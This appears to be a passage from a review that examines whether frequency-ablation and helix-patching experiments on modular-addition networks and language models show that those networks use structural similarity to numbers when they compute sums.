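| Neurons | Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons | Keep only the waves in a + b | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Neurons, as the readout uses them | Keep only the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons, as the readout uses them | Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Logits | Keep only the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
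| Logits, four other networks | Remove the key frequencies | 6.5 to 11 |

Removing the ten directions is an internal intervention, but the part of the network that comes after it only forms weighted sums. Nanda and colleagues chose the ten directions because the weights in those sums respond to them. Removing them leaves almost nothing for the weights to respond to, so the answer is bound to get worse. The same would happen in any network whose output weights responded to only ten directions, whatever those directions encoded.

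Both internal edits also come too late to test the most interesting step, where the network combines the point for a with the point for b. If the network exploits the arrangement of its number circle, it does so in that step, which is already complete at the ten directions.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned the two logit edits into measurements that they could repeat throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are gone and everything else remains. Training then divides into three phases:

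| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network learned the training sums without the key frequencies, since excluded loss (the training loss with those frequencies deleted) still fell. In the second, the network relied increasingly on those frequencies to solve the same sums, although its ordinary training loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only in the third phase, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. In a network trained without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never generalised.

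Of these results, the rise in excluded loss bears most directly on whether the network exploits similarity, because it distinguishes the network from a memorised list. An idealised list would give the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0, a pattern that contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. Deleting five of them would lower the right answer's score to 1 − 10/113, or about 0.91, and no wrong answer would score above 0.09. The list would therefore still get every sum right, whereas the trained network fails after the same deletion.

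Keeping frequencies is a much weaker test than deleting them. If we keep only the five key frequencies in the idealised list, the score for candidate c becomes proportional to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over those frequencies, which is the score a network adding by rotation would give. This sum is largest at the right answer, so the list again gets every sum right.

If a list stored only the 3,830 training sums, with a score of 0 for everything else, the filtered list would still rank the right answer first for most of the missing sums. The filter in effect averages the scores of sums that have the same answer, so the missing sums receive scores from the stored ones. The generalisation would come from the experimenter's filter, because it groups the sums by a + b.

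Unlike accuracy, loss can distinguish the incomplete list from Nanda's finished network after filtering. Filtering shrinks the list's scores to less than 3 per cent of their original size, so its loss would stay close to that of uniform guessing. In Nanda's network, the same filter lowered a loss that was already tiny. High accuracy after filtering should therefore be treated as weak evidence unless the researchers also report the loss, or what happens when they delete the same frequencies.

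### Deleting frequencies before the network adds

A better test would delete a frequency from the embedding and let the attention and MLP layers compute with the rest. Nanda and colleagues report no such experiment in the paper or its appendices. The appendices do describe edits to the attention layer, but these are much less selective. Setting the output of all the attention heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3, which shows that the network depends on these heads but not what they contribute.

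Two later studies did intervene at the input. Zhong and colleagues took transformers trained to add modulo 59 and replaced the whole embedding with a version containing only one or a few of its circles. They compared a standard transformer, which they took to use the Clock algorithm, with one whose attention was fixed and uniform, which they took to use the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, the standard network still got every sum right and the uniform-attention network got 91.4 per cent right. With a single circle, the uniform-attention network got 32.8 per cent right, far above the 1.7 per cent expected by chance.

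Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, added a control that the earlier experiments lacked. They trained MLP networks to add modulo 31, which has only 15 frequencies, and ranked the frequencies by their size in the first layer's weights. They then removed from those weights either the strongest few frequencies or the same number chosen at random. The figures below are test accuracies averaged over five networks trained in the ordinary way.

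| Frequencies removed | The strongest | A random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 19% | 62% |
| 8 | 6% | 44% |
| 10 | 2% | 27% |

Chance accuracy is about 3 per cent. In every network, removing the strongest frequencies did more damage than removing the same number of random ones, for every number from 2 to 14. The damage therefore depended on which frequencies were removed. Removing random frequencies also did harm, partly because a random choice among 15 frequencies often includes some of the strong ones.

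Sager and colleagues also varied the training method. In one version, every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, and the resulting networks relied on more frequencies. Their accuracy after the four strongest frequencies were removed was 73 per cent, compared with 44 per cent without this change. The damage from removing a given number of frequencies therefore depends on how much redundancy training has built in, as well as on how the network adds.

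Both studies make their edit before the non-linear processing, which includes the step that combines a with b, and show that this processing needs the periodic components of the input. This comes closer to showing causal sensitivity than the logit experiment could, but deleting a component removes information about the numbers and also changes how they relate to one another.

### The Pizza passes the same tests

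Nanda and colleagues interpreted their ablations as confirming that the network adds angles using trigonometric identities, as the Clock algorithm does. But the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates, relies on the same frequencies, so deleting them would affect it in much the same way.

The Pizza algorithm needs no multiplication because neurons can use absolute values to double an angle. If the average has angle t, the sum has angle 2t, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any t. Both expressions equal 1 at t = 0 and 0 at 45 degrees, while at 30 degrees they equal 0.37 and 0.5. Two neurons that replace negative values with zero can together produce an absolute value, so a layer of them can form cos(w(a + b)) from the average. The score still contains the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

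Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits replaces this factor with its average over all differences between a and b, which is 2/π, or about 0.64. The factor's variation around that average produces waves at other multiples of the frequency, which the filter deletes. This leaves 0.64 cos(w(a + b − c)), a pure Clock score. Filtering therefore gives nearly opposite points a substantial score, where a Pizza network's own score almost vanishes. It would probably lower the loss of a Pizza network, just as it lowered the loss of Nanda's network.

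If the key frequencies were deleted from a Pizza network's logits, the remaining logits would favour the right answer when a and b are close on the circle and disfavour it when they are far apart. The average loss would still rise steeply. So if researchers report only average losses, both halves of the standard experiment give the same result for the Clock and the Pizza.

A good statistical fit to the Clock formula doesn't prove that a network uses the Clock algorithm either. Sager and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained 81 per cent of the variance in artificial Pizza logits, and that the Pizza formula explained the same share for artificial Clock logits. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of Clock scores explained 95 per cent of the variance in their network's logits. Because this exceeds the 81 per cent expected from a perfect Pizza, it is better evidence of Clock-like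 output than the ablations are, but it doesn't show how the network computes that output.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) studies networks designed to generalise sooner. It restricts their logits to the five strongest frequencies in their combined output weights and concludes that the networks rely on the same Fourier-based solution as earlier ones, not on an alternative. The restriction can support the claim that five frequencies are enough for the answers, but not this stronger conclusion, because it cannot rule out the Pizza algorithm. If accuracy were the only measure, it could not rule out a memorised list either.

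Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by which sums fail. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, the uniform-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues also defined distance irrelevance, which is how much the correct answer's logit varies among sums with the same a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. It is near 0 when a − b largely determines the logit. It was 0.17 for the uniform-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

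Sager and colleagues applied the same measure to their networks and found values between 0.976 and 0.990. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improved the fit by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza logits. They concluded from these two measurements, without using the frequency removals, that none of their networks used the Pizza.

### The approximate Chinese remainder account

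A third description differs more in approach. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. A network could add modulo 91 by computing the two remainders of the sum separately and finding the one answer that fits both.

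This cannot work exactly for 113, because 113 is prime and does not split into smaller moduli. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. For each frequency, a neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and its response fades towards the edges. Across several frequencies, only the right answer lies near the centre of every group.

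Nanda's key frequencies provide an example. On the circle for frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn of 113. If the right answer is 50, it scores 1 on this circle, but 42 and 58 score 0.998, and 34 and 66 score 0.994. On the circle for frequency 35, 42 and 58 score only −0.99, but 34 and 66 still score 0.96. Those two then get low scores at frequency 52. Each frequency narrows the set of likely answers, as each remainder does in the exact theorem.

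The account also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to keep the right answer comfortably ahead of the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that four frequencies drawn at random have at least an even chance of keeping every wrong answer more than a tenth below the right one. The networks they trained followed the same logarithmic trend over a wide range of moduli. With modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks more often learned frequencies that divide the modulus and so pick out exact groups, as the theorem would suggest.

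Deleting a frequency has the same effect on this account as on the others. It removes one of the clues, so wrong answers that only that clue had ruled out become competitive. McCracken and colleagues present the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out their more general procedure, so their account conflicts only with the claim that rotation is the best description of what the network does.

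That difference matters for structural representation. In the Clock description, the network transforms one point on a circle into another, and the transformation mirrors addition. In McCracken's description, each neuron looks more like a detector that is active when the answer belongs to a certain group, and the readout adds up the detectors' outputs. The groups still depend on which numbers are neighbours on the circle, so the second description also relies on the circle. But an ablation result that fits both descriptions cannot show whether the arrangement of the points matters beyond determining what each neuron responds to.

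Replacing neurons with formulas is no more decisive. Nanda's formulas contained products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which looked like signs of the multiplication that the Clock requires. McCracken and colleagues examined each neuron's input, before the neuron cuts off negative values, and found that in the first layer the sum of one wave in a and one in b described it well. In MLP networks, they could replace all the neurons' inputs with such sums and keep 100 per cent test accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because cutting off the negative part of such a sum creates products. The products in Nanda's formulas therefore need not come from an earlier multiplication step.

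### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different at all

Ablation's failure to separate networks said to use the Clock from those said to use the Pizza would matter less if both were doing the same thing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue roughly that they are. Their evidence that a supposed Clock network fills a disc instead of tracing a ring is part of a wider claim about the geometry of all these networks.

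They assume that each first-layer neuron receives a plain sum of one wave in a and one in b, as McCracken and colleagues found. A wave's phase sets where it peaks. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together contain only the sum of the two points, and those sums fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep both points separately, and the pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of the torus. The Clock requires a ring of finished sums at this stage, which neither arrangement provides.

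Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined hundreds of trained networks. Transformers with standard or uniform attention had mostly equal phases, and in the released examples of each, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation among the neurons of a frequency. Networks that received a and b side by side, through separate weights, formed a torus instead. The researchers believe all these networks approximate a single mapping, from pairs of points to points on a circle, and differ only in how they compute it.

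This helps explain Sager's results. Those networks also received a and b through separate weights, so we would expect a torus. With a torus, we would not expect weaker scores when a and b are far apart. The networks' high distance irrelevance therefore rules out the Pizza, but it does not show that they multiply as the Clock does.

The claim that the two kinds of transformer are the same is somewhat too strong. Every statistical comparison in the appendices finds a significant difference between them, and the difference is large on one of the measures that Zhong and colleagues designed. A few neurons in the first MLP layer of the standard transformers also respond directly to a + b, which suggests that attention does a little multiplying in those networks. Standard transformers range widely between the two extremes, and no single measure always identifies which kind of attention a network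 has. The networks seem to share most of their geometry and to vary in how far the strength of their answers depends on a − b.

### What frequency ablation establishes

These accounts disagree about the algorithm, but in all of them the network places numbers on the same few circles and scores each candidate answer by how close it lies to a + b on those circles. Controlled frequency ablations support this shared description. Removing the key frequencies harms performance while removing the others does not, and removing the strongest frequencies does more harm than removing random ones. The same deletion has little effect on a network that is still memorising but ruins its performance once it has generalised.

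The experiments therefore show that the network uses the circles at five of the six frequencies in Nanda's embedding, though the sixth may be an unused by-product of training. They also rule out the possibility that the network relies on a memorised list and merely happens to have periodic weights. A list that spread its scores over all the frequencies would have kept working after five were removed, as the network's own early, memorised solution did.

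These experiments also narrow down what the vehicle could be. A claim that the network exploits a similarity could previously have concerned any of the 56 frequencies, or some feature of the weights that is not periodic. Now it concerns a handful of circles that an experimenter can measure, rearrange and compare with arithmetic. Each ablation either left a circle in place or removed it, and none rearranged the numbers on a circle. The evidence that the network depends on having these circles is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it depends on how the numbers are arranged on them.

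## Whether removing a frequency lowers structural similarity

The causal-relevance criterion is about changes in the degree of similarity, so an experiment can only test it by changing that degree. Deleting a frequency removes one number circle from a network that usually has several. But when the modulus is prime, each circle already mirrors the whole of modular addition, so a network with four circles may resemble arithmetic as completely as one with five.

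### One circle mirrors the whole task

On the circle of frequency k, the number a sits at ka/113 of a turn. Two different numbers a and b would share a point only if k(a − b) were a multiple of 113, which is impossible because 113 is prime and divides neither k nor a − b. So each of the 113 numbers has its own point. The angles of a and b also add up to the angle of a + b, apart from whole turns, in all 12,769 sums. A single circle at any non-zero frequency is therefore a complete structural correspondence.

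Nanda and colleagues found five key frequencies. Each arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order, but all five circles preserve the same additions, so each is a complete copy of the same structure. Removing one frequency therefore leaves four circles that are as structurally similar to addition as before.

The effect of removing a frequency depends on whether the modulus is prime. Modulo 12, the circle of frequency 3 has only four points, and 1, 5 and 9 share one of them, so a number's position on the circle gives only its remainder on division by 4. The circle of frequency 4 has three points and gives the remainder on division by 3. A network with only these two circles could still get every sum right, because the two remainders together determine a number from 0 to 11. Deleting frequency 4 would leave three equally good answers to every sum. In such a network, deletion would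 lower the structural similarity by an amount an experimenter could predict.

### What the other circles add

Adding circles widens the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong answers' scores. Suppose an idealised network scores each candidate c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over its circles with equal weight. The table shows the scores for Nanda's five key frequencies, calculated from this formula for this report rather than measured in the trained network.

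| Circles present | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead | Gap between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single one | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | Depends on the frequency |
| All five | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 16 |
| All but 14 | 4 | 2.54 | 1.46 | 22 |
| All but 35 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 24 |
| All but 41 | 4 | 3.01 | 0.99 | 48 |
| All but 42 | 4 | 2.90 | 1.10 | 39 |
| All but 52 | 4 | 3.24 | 0.76 | 16 |

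With all five circles, the highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 away from the right one. It scores more than 0.94 on three of the circles and 0.34 on the circle of frequency 41. Its score is negative only on the circle of frequency 52, where the formula gives −0.65 (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56). Deleting frequency 52 therefore helps this wrong answer most.

The correct answer keeps its lead while any circle remains, because every wrong answer scores less than 1 on every circle. The idealised network therefore gets all 12,769 sums right with five circles, four or even one, and falls to chance only when the last circle is removed. Its tolerance of error shrinks as circles are removed.

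The smaller lead raises the loss because the network turns scores into probabilities. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as the best wrong one, the idealised network would have to multiply its scores by about 1.9 with all five circles, by 6.1 without frequency 52, and by about 3,000 with a single circle. Multiplying by 3,000 takes large weights, which weight decay penalises. So when Nanda and colleagues deleted one key frequency and the loss rose, the smaller lead could explain the rise without any fall in similarity.

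The lead also helps explain why networks learn several circles. McCracken and colleagues note that single-frequency solutions are possible but have poor margins, and they found them only at the edge of their search over training settings. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that one kind of network, with a limit on the size of its weights, must use every frequency to reach the largest possible margin. With modulus 113, such a network would use 56 frequencies, each carrying a complete copy of the same structure.

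### Trained networks need several circles

Trained networks depend on their extra circles much more than the idealised network does. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained MLP networks to add modulo 59 and then deleted all but a few circles. The networks could not do the task with one circle, still had considerable loss with two, and had close to zero loss with three.

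Ding and colleagues point out that one circle would be enough for the Clock algorithm, and they tried to make networks learn with fewer than three by deleting frequencies from the embedding before training. A network that started with only its most promising circle brought others back and ended with four. One that started with its two most promising circles learned the task with those two and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. Networks that started with one or two circles chosen at random struggled and ended with at least three.

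The networks that Sager and colleagues trained on arithmetic modulo 31 behaved similarly. Test accuracy was 23 per cent with only the two strongest input frequencies left, 57 per cent with four and 97 per cent with eight, even though one circle would in principle be enough because 31 is prime.

The likely reason is that real scores follow the ideal formula only loosely. Sager and colleagues fitted the formula to the logits of networks with nearly perfect accuracy, and it explained only 57 per cent of the variance. Yet when they fitted it on the training sums alone, the formula got every test sum right. The unexplained part differed greatly between networks with different starting weights, so there was little sign of a second shared method. It acts much like noise, except that a given network makes the same error every time it sees the same sum. With modulus 31, a single circle gives the correct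 answer a lead of only about 0.02, which even small errors can overturn.

The number of circles also doesn't predict which of two networks will do better. Another network that Nanda and colleagues trained had three key frequencies and a loss of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, slightly lower than the 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the network with five. The waves that the output weights picked up from its neurons were nearly four times as large on average, which presumably made up for having fewer circles. If every circle added to the similarity, and greater similarity made networks do better, the network with three should have done worse.

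### The helix has parts that are not copies

Each circle in a language model's number helix has the same structure as addition modulo its period, so different circles preserve different information. The period-10 circle, for instance, preserves only the units digit. If we delete the period-100 circle, only the helix's straight line distinguishes 42 from 52.

Deleting the period-10 circle does less damage in principle, because the circles of periods 2 and 5 together still determine the units digit. For example, an even number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 must end in 2. The period-100 circle also encodes the digit, but much less clearly, since neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the period-10 circle.

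The helix also has some redundancy, because the straight line alone would preserve all of ordinary addition if a model's states were perfectly precise. But real states are imprecise, and each part of the helix makes different relations easy to recover, so deleting a part can destroy relations that no other part preserves as precisely. There is therefore a stronger case that deletion lowers structural similarity in the helix than in a network with a prime modulus.

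### Measures of the degree of similarity

The criterion of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski requires a degree of similarity but does not specify how to calculate it for a network. The table lists some possible measures and how deleting one of five perfect circles would affect each.

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of deleting one of five perfect circles |
|---|---|---|
| Sums preserved | Share of sums for which the angles add up correctly | None |
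| Match of distances | How well distances between states follow distances between numbers | May rise or fall |
| Circular fit | Share of the variation that waves of the right kind explain | None |
| Fourier fraction | Share of the neurons' variation that depends only on a + b | None, if they respond only to a + b |
| Parallelogram count | Pairs of numbers with equal sums whose vectors also have equal sums | None |

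The share of sums preserved is the measure that follows most directly from the definition of structural similarity. It stays at 100 per cent as we delete circles, until none is left, but it changes gradually as we rearrange the numbers. Swapping the points for two of the 113 numbers breaks nearly every sum in which either number is an input or the answer, so about 12,100 of the 12,769 sums (94.8 per cent) are preserved. Swapping ten separate pairs preserves about 56 per cent.

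This measure is weak because perfect circles are easy to find. Ding and colleagues observe that if an embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, even random vectors almost certainly contain a perfect circle of every frequency, with one weighted sum of the coordinates giving the cosines and another giving the sines. Nanda's embedding had 128 dimensions for 113 numbers, so it would have contained all 56 circles before training. When Ding and colleagues froze random embeddings and trained only the later layers, test loss was much lower once the embedding had more dimensions than the modulus. Networks may therefore be able to use such circles, but the presence of a circle doesn't show that a network uses it. The measure must count only circles that affect later processing.

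Modular addition doesn't involve distance, so matching distances is a poor alternative. When Nanda's five circles are combined, each with radius 1, consecutive numbers are 3.7 apart, while numbers that differ by 16 are only 2.2 apart. Comparing these with ordinary distances between numbers would give a low score to a structure that preserves every sum. With all 56 circles at equal size, every pair of numbers is equally far apart. The same is true of arbitrary vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, so distances would no longer distinguish the circles from a memorised list's labels.

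Measures of circular fit also have problems. Ding and colleagues' measure, circularity, is 1 when the numbers' positions along a direction form a perfect wave. In untrained embeddings, it rose with the number of dimensions, and the evidence that it predicted which circles would survive training was inconclusive. Sager and colleagues' fit to the logits does not closely track success either. For networks trained with one optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the formula explained 46 per cent of the variance and accuracy was 99.8 per cent. With another optimiser, the formula explained more of the variance, 55 per cent, but accuracy was lower, at 97.5 per cent. The fit also measures the network's output, whereas the criterion requires a measure of the vehicle.

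*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) introduces the Fourier fraction, which is computed from internal states. It measures what fraction of the variation in hidden neurons' responses around their averages, across all pairs of inputs, depends only on a + b. A network with a separate detector for each possible answer would score 1, the maximum, because each detector's response depends only on a + b. The Fourier fraction can therefore show that a network has computed the sum, but not that its states are arranged like the numbers.

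### Counting parallelograms

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) came closest to relating a graded measure of structure to success. They mainly studied ordinary addition, using a small network that gives each number a trainable vector, adds the two input vectors, and passes the sum to a decoder that produces the answer.

Liu and colleagues' measure is the number of parallelograms in an embedding divided by the number possible. For example, 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 are both 14. If the vectors for 5 and 9 add up to the same total as those for 6 and 8, the four vectors form a parallelogram. The decoder then receives the same input for both sums and has to give the same answer, so a network that has learned 6 + 8 will also get 5 + 9 right, even if 5 + 9 was not in its training data. Evenly spaced points on a line score 1, and random vectors nearly always score 0.

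Of two example networks that added the numbers 0 to 10, the one that scored 0 got about 10 per cent of unseen sums right, and the one that scored 0.6 got about 90 per cent right. For a larger comparison, Liu and colleagues used the numbers 0 to 9, which give 55 different sums if 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count as one. They trained many networks on different shares of these sums and predicted each network's accuracy from its embedding, counting a sum as correct if it was in the training set or if a parallelogram connected it to one that was. The predicted and measured accuracies agreed well.

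This result is a correlation. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of training data, which affects both the embedding and what the decoder learns, so it could have caused both the structure and the accuracy. They didn't alter the parallelograms in a trained network to see whether its accuracy changed. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the prediction counts every training sum as correct and the networks had learned to get those sums right. Still, the argument about 5 + 9 goes beyond correlation, because a parallelogram in this design guarantees that two sums receive the same answer, so breaking parallelograms would probably lower accuracy.

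The count is hard to apply to number circles. Two different pairs of points on a circle have the same vector sum only if each pair consists of opposite points, and no two points are opposite when the modulus is odd. A perfect circle for modulus 113 would therefore score 0, as random vectors do. Liu and colleagues recognise a related limitation, which is that points that do not form parallelograms by ordinary distance may still function as parallelograms for the decoder if it treats a whole slice of the circle alike. We could repair the measure by adding angles instead of vectors, but then a single circle would get the maximum score, and deleting the others would again leave the score unchanged.

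They also point out that the count is too strict when there are many dimensions. A network could arrange the numbers in a perfect line along one dimension and scatter them along the rest. It would score close to 0 but could still add well if the decoder ignored the scattered dimensions.

Liu and colleagues report that the numbers lay on a circle in a version of their small network that added modulo 11 and got about 90 per cent of unseen sums right. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, a circle appeared in the embedding when the transformer began to generalise perfectly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to show that networks generalise only when they have such a structure.

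### Similarity in a noisy vehicle

A defender of the criterion could reply that similarity should be measured by how reliably the relations among the network's actual states match addition, not by the geometry of perfect circles. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's vehicles are physical parts of a mechanism, and in a real network the points are slightly out of place and later layers add further errors. On a single circle with 113 numbers, neighbouring points are about 3.2 degrees apart, so small errors are enough to confuse them. On this view, extra copies increase similarity because they make the match more reliable.

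Suppose each circle adds an independent random error to the right answer's lead, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one circle, the lead is only 0.0015, so the nearest wrong answer wins almost half the time. With five circles, the lead is nearly 11 times the standard deviation of the combined error. Without frequency 52, it is still 3.8 times as large, so mistakes are rare but no longer negligible. Deleting frequencies would then lower similarity gradually, and success would fall with it. This fits Ding and Sager's results better than the idealised network does.

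The reply is reasonable, and researchers already use measures of this kind. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* calculates the expected lead and its variance for three idealised networks built from cosine or square waves, and uses the signal-to-noise ratio to measure performance. All three networks would almost certainly reach perfect accuracy with unlimited neurons, so accuracy could not rank them in that limit.

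But the ratio of lead to error in the final scores is very close to a measure of success, so if we call this ratio "similarity", it is almost trivial that similarity and success fall together. The defender needs to measure errors in the internal states, for instance by how far each number's point lies from its ideal position, and then predict the loss from those errors. This is harder when errors arise in later layers, because they are not visible in the embedding.

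Even with better measurement, another difficulty would remain: extra circles help because they move the numbers further apart, and a memorised list benefits from that too. Five circles of the same frequency would give a lead of only 0.008, whereas five different frequencies give 2.41, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. When all the circles have radius 1, the squared distance between the two closest numbers is exactly twice the lead. In a memorised list, moving the vectors further apart makes errors less likely to turn one entry into another, although the list makes no use of the relations among those vectors.

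Deleting a frequency from noisy circles thus makes the match with addition less reliable and also brings the representations of the numbers closer together. Either change could cause the resulting drop in success, so even a smooth decline as more frequencies are deleted would not show that the network exploits the match.

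## Removing and replacing the number helix in language models

Deleting a circle is more informative in a language model than in a small network with a prime modulus, because the parts of a number helix are not complete copies of one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark deleted the whole helix from a language model's internal states. They also built artificial states from the helix formula and substituted them for the model's own to see whether the model still favoured the right answer. The two experiments support different conclusions, and neither changes how the numbers are arranged.

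### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent, and all three were less accurate on large numbers. Prompts with only the sum, such as "17+25=", gave much worse results, so the prompts for GPT-J and Pythia began with "Output ONLY a number", and Llama's began by describing the sum as a correct addition problem. Each model treats every number up to 198, the largest possible answer, as a single token.

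Most of the experiments concern the state at the position of the first number, a. These models process text from left to right, so this state cannot depend on b, which comes later. Each layer therefore has 100 such states, one for each value of a. In GPT-J, each state is a list of 4,096 values.

To fit a helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark first write each number as the list B(a), which describes its place on the line and the four circles. For 17 the nine entries are

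B(17) = [17, −1, 0, −0.809, 0.588, −0.309, −0.951, 0.482, 0.876].

Linear regression then finds nine weights for each coordinate of the state, one for each entry. These weights bring the weighted sum of the entries as close as possible to that coordinate's actual values across the 100 numbers. Together, the weights for all coordinates make up the matrix C, and multiplying C by B(17) gives the fitted state for 17. Before the regression, Kantamneni and Tegmark compressed the states to 100 dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Since 100 points can vary along at most 99 directions, the compression should lose almost nothing.

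The third entry of B(a), the sine of period 2, is zero for every whole number, so the fitted helix has only eight dimensions. Having only eight adjustable weights per coordinate to match 100 values limits how well the formula could fit states with no periodic order.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted helices with fewer circles and kept the periods that worked best when they put the fitted states into the model. For Pythia, the best three-circle helix left out period 2, the best two-circle helix kept periods 10 and 100, and the best single circle had period 100. This order makes sense because a number's position on the period-10 circle already determines its positions on the circles of periods 2 and 5.

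### Removing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark took GPT-J's state for *a* at each layer and deleted the part that lay along the helix's directions. This hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as deleting the entire state.

A model that has b but no information about a can do little better than guess among 100 possible answers. Deleting a few directions was nearly as harmful as deleting all 4,096, so the remaining directions must contain little that GPT-J can use for adding, which rules out a spare copy of the number elsewhere in the state. The experiment also acts earlier than Nanda's edits to the logits, since it removes the helix before GPT-J combines a with b.

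But the helix's directions also distinguish the numbers from one another. Each of the 100 numbers has its own position on the helix, and deleting the helix's directions makes those positions the same. Removal would do just as much damage to a model that looked up its sums in a memorised list. It therefore shows that GPT-J depends on the subspace (the set of directions that the helix spans), but not what GPT-J uses the subspace for.

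Kantamneni and Tegmark do not report deleting a random subspace of the same size as a control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) explains that researchers usually want this control because deleting any set of directions can itself do damage. In nine of its ten comparisons on small networks, deleting the directions that carried a piece of information reduced performance by 78 to 98 per cent on a relative scale, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4 per cent. Random deletions became destructive when they removed most of a layer with only 128 dimensions.

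The missing control, deleting nine random directions, probably would not have changed the result for GPT-J. Nine random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only about 0.2 per cent of a state's squared length, so deleting them would probably do no visible harm, and passing this control would prove little. A better comparison would delete nine random directions chosen from those along which the number states vary. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, similarly drew their random subspaces from the main directions of variation.

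*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a language model that represents its character count on a different helix and uses the count to break lines. Deleting the three main directions of variation among the count states sharply raised the model's error, while deleting random directions had no effect. However, deleting the directions of a fitted helix had little effect except at larger line widths. A fitted helix can therefore miss directions that a model relies on, though the one fitted to GPT-J evidently did not miss many.

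### Replacing the state with a fitted helix

The replacement experiments use activation patching, which copies an internal state into a run of the model where it would not normally occur. For example, while GPT-J computes 64 + 25, the experimenter overwrites its state for 64 at one layer with its state for 17, taken from a run on 17 + 25. If the later layers use that state, the logit for 42 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured this rise and averaged it over 100 pairs of sums, using only sums the model could solve.

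They then repeated the procedure with artificial states, inserting the fitted state for 17 instead of GPT-J's actual one. They compared the fitted state with other approximations that had up to nine components. The figures below show each kind of state at the layer where it worked best.

| State inserted for a | Rise in the right answer's logit | Share of the true state's effect |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 8.34 | 100% |
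| Fitted helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with powers of a up to the ninth | 3.09 | 37% |

These experiments show that states built from a short periodic formula are enough to produce most of the effect of GPT-J's own states. Removing a subspace could not show this, because the subspace may be necessary and still contain much more than a helix.

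The helix restores more of the answer's logit than the first nine principal components do. No nine directions can capture more of the variation among the states than those components, so the helix captures no more of it and probably less. Later layers must therefore respond more strongly to the periodic part of the state than its size alone would suggest.

The polynomial's poor result shows that GPT-J needs more than a different state for each number, since the polynomial's formula includes a itself and so provides that. Smooth powers of a cannot follow a pattern that repeats every two, five or ten numbers, so the fitted states differ from GPT-J's own in ways that affect later layers. This result alone does not distinguish addition from a lookup, because a memorised list would also fail if someone replaced its entries with poor copies.

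The straight line contributes relatively little, since the circles alone achieve 82 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most of the helix's components point in independent directions, but the line and the sine of period 100 overlap. Over one cycle from 0 to 99, that sine tends to be high for small numbers and low for large ones, so it can partly replace the line. GPT-J may therefore still use a number's size, even though leaving out the line causes only a small loss.

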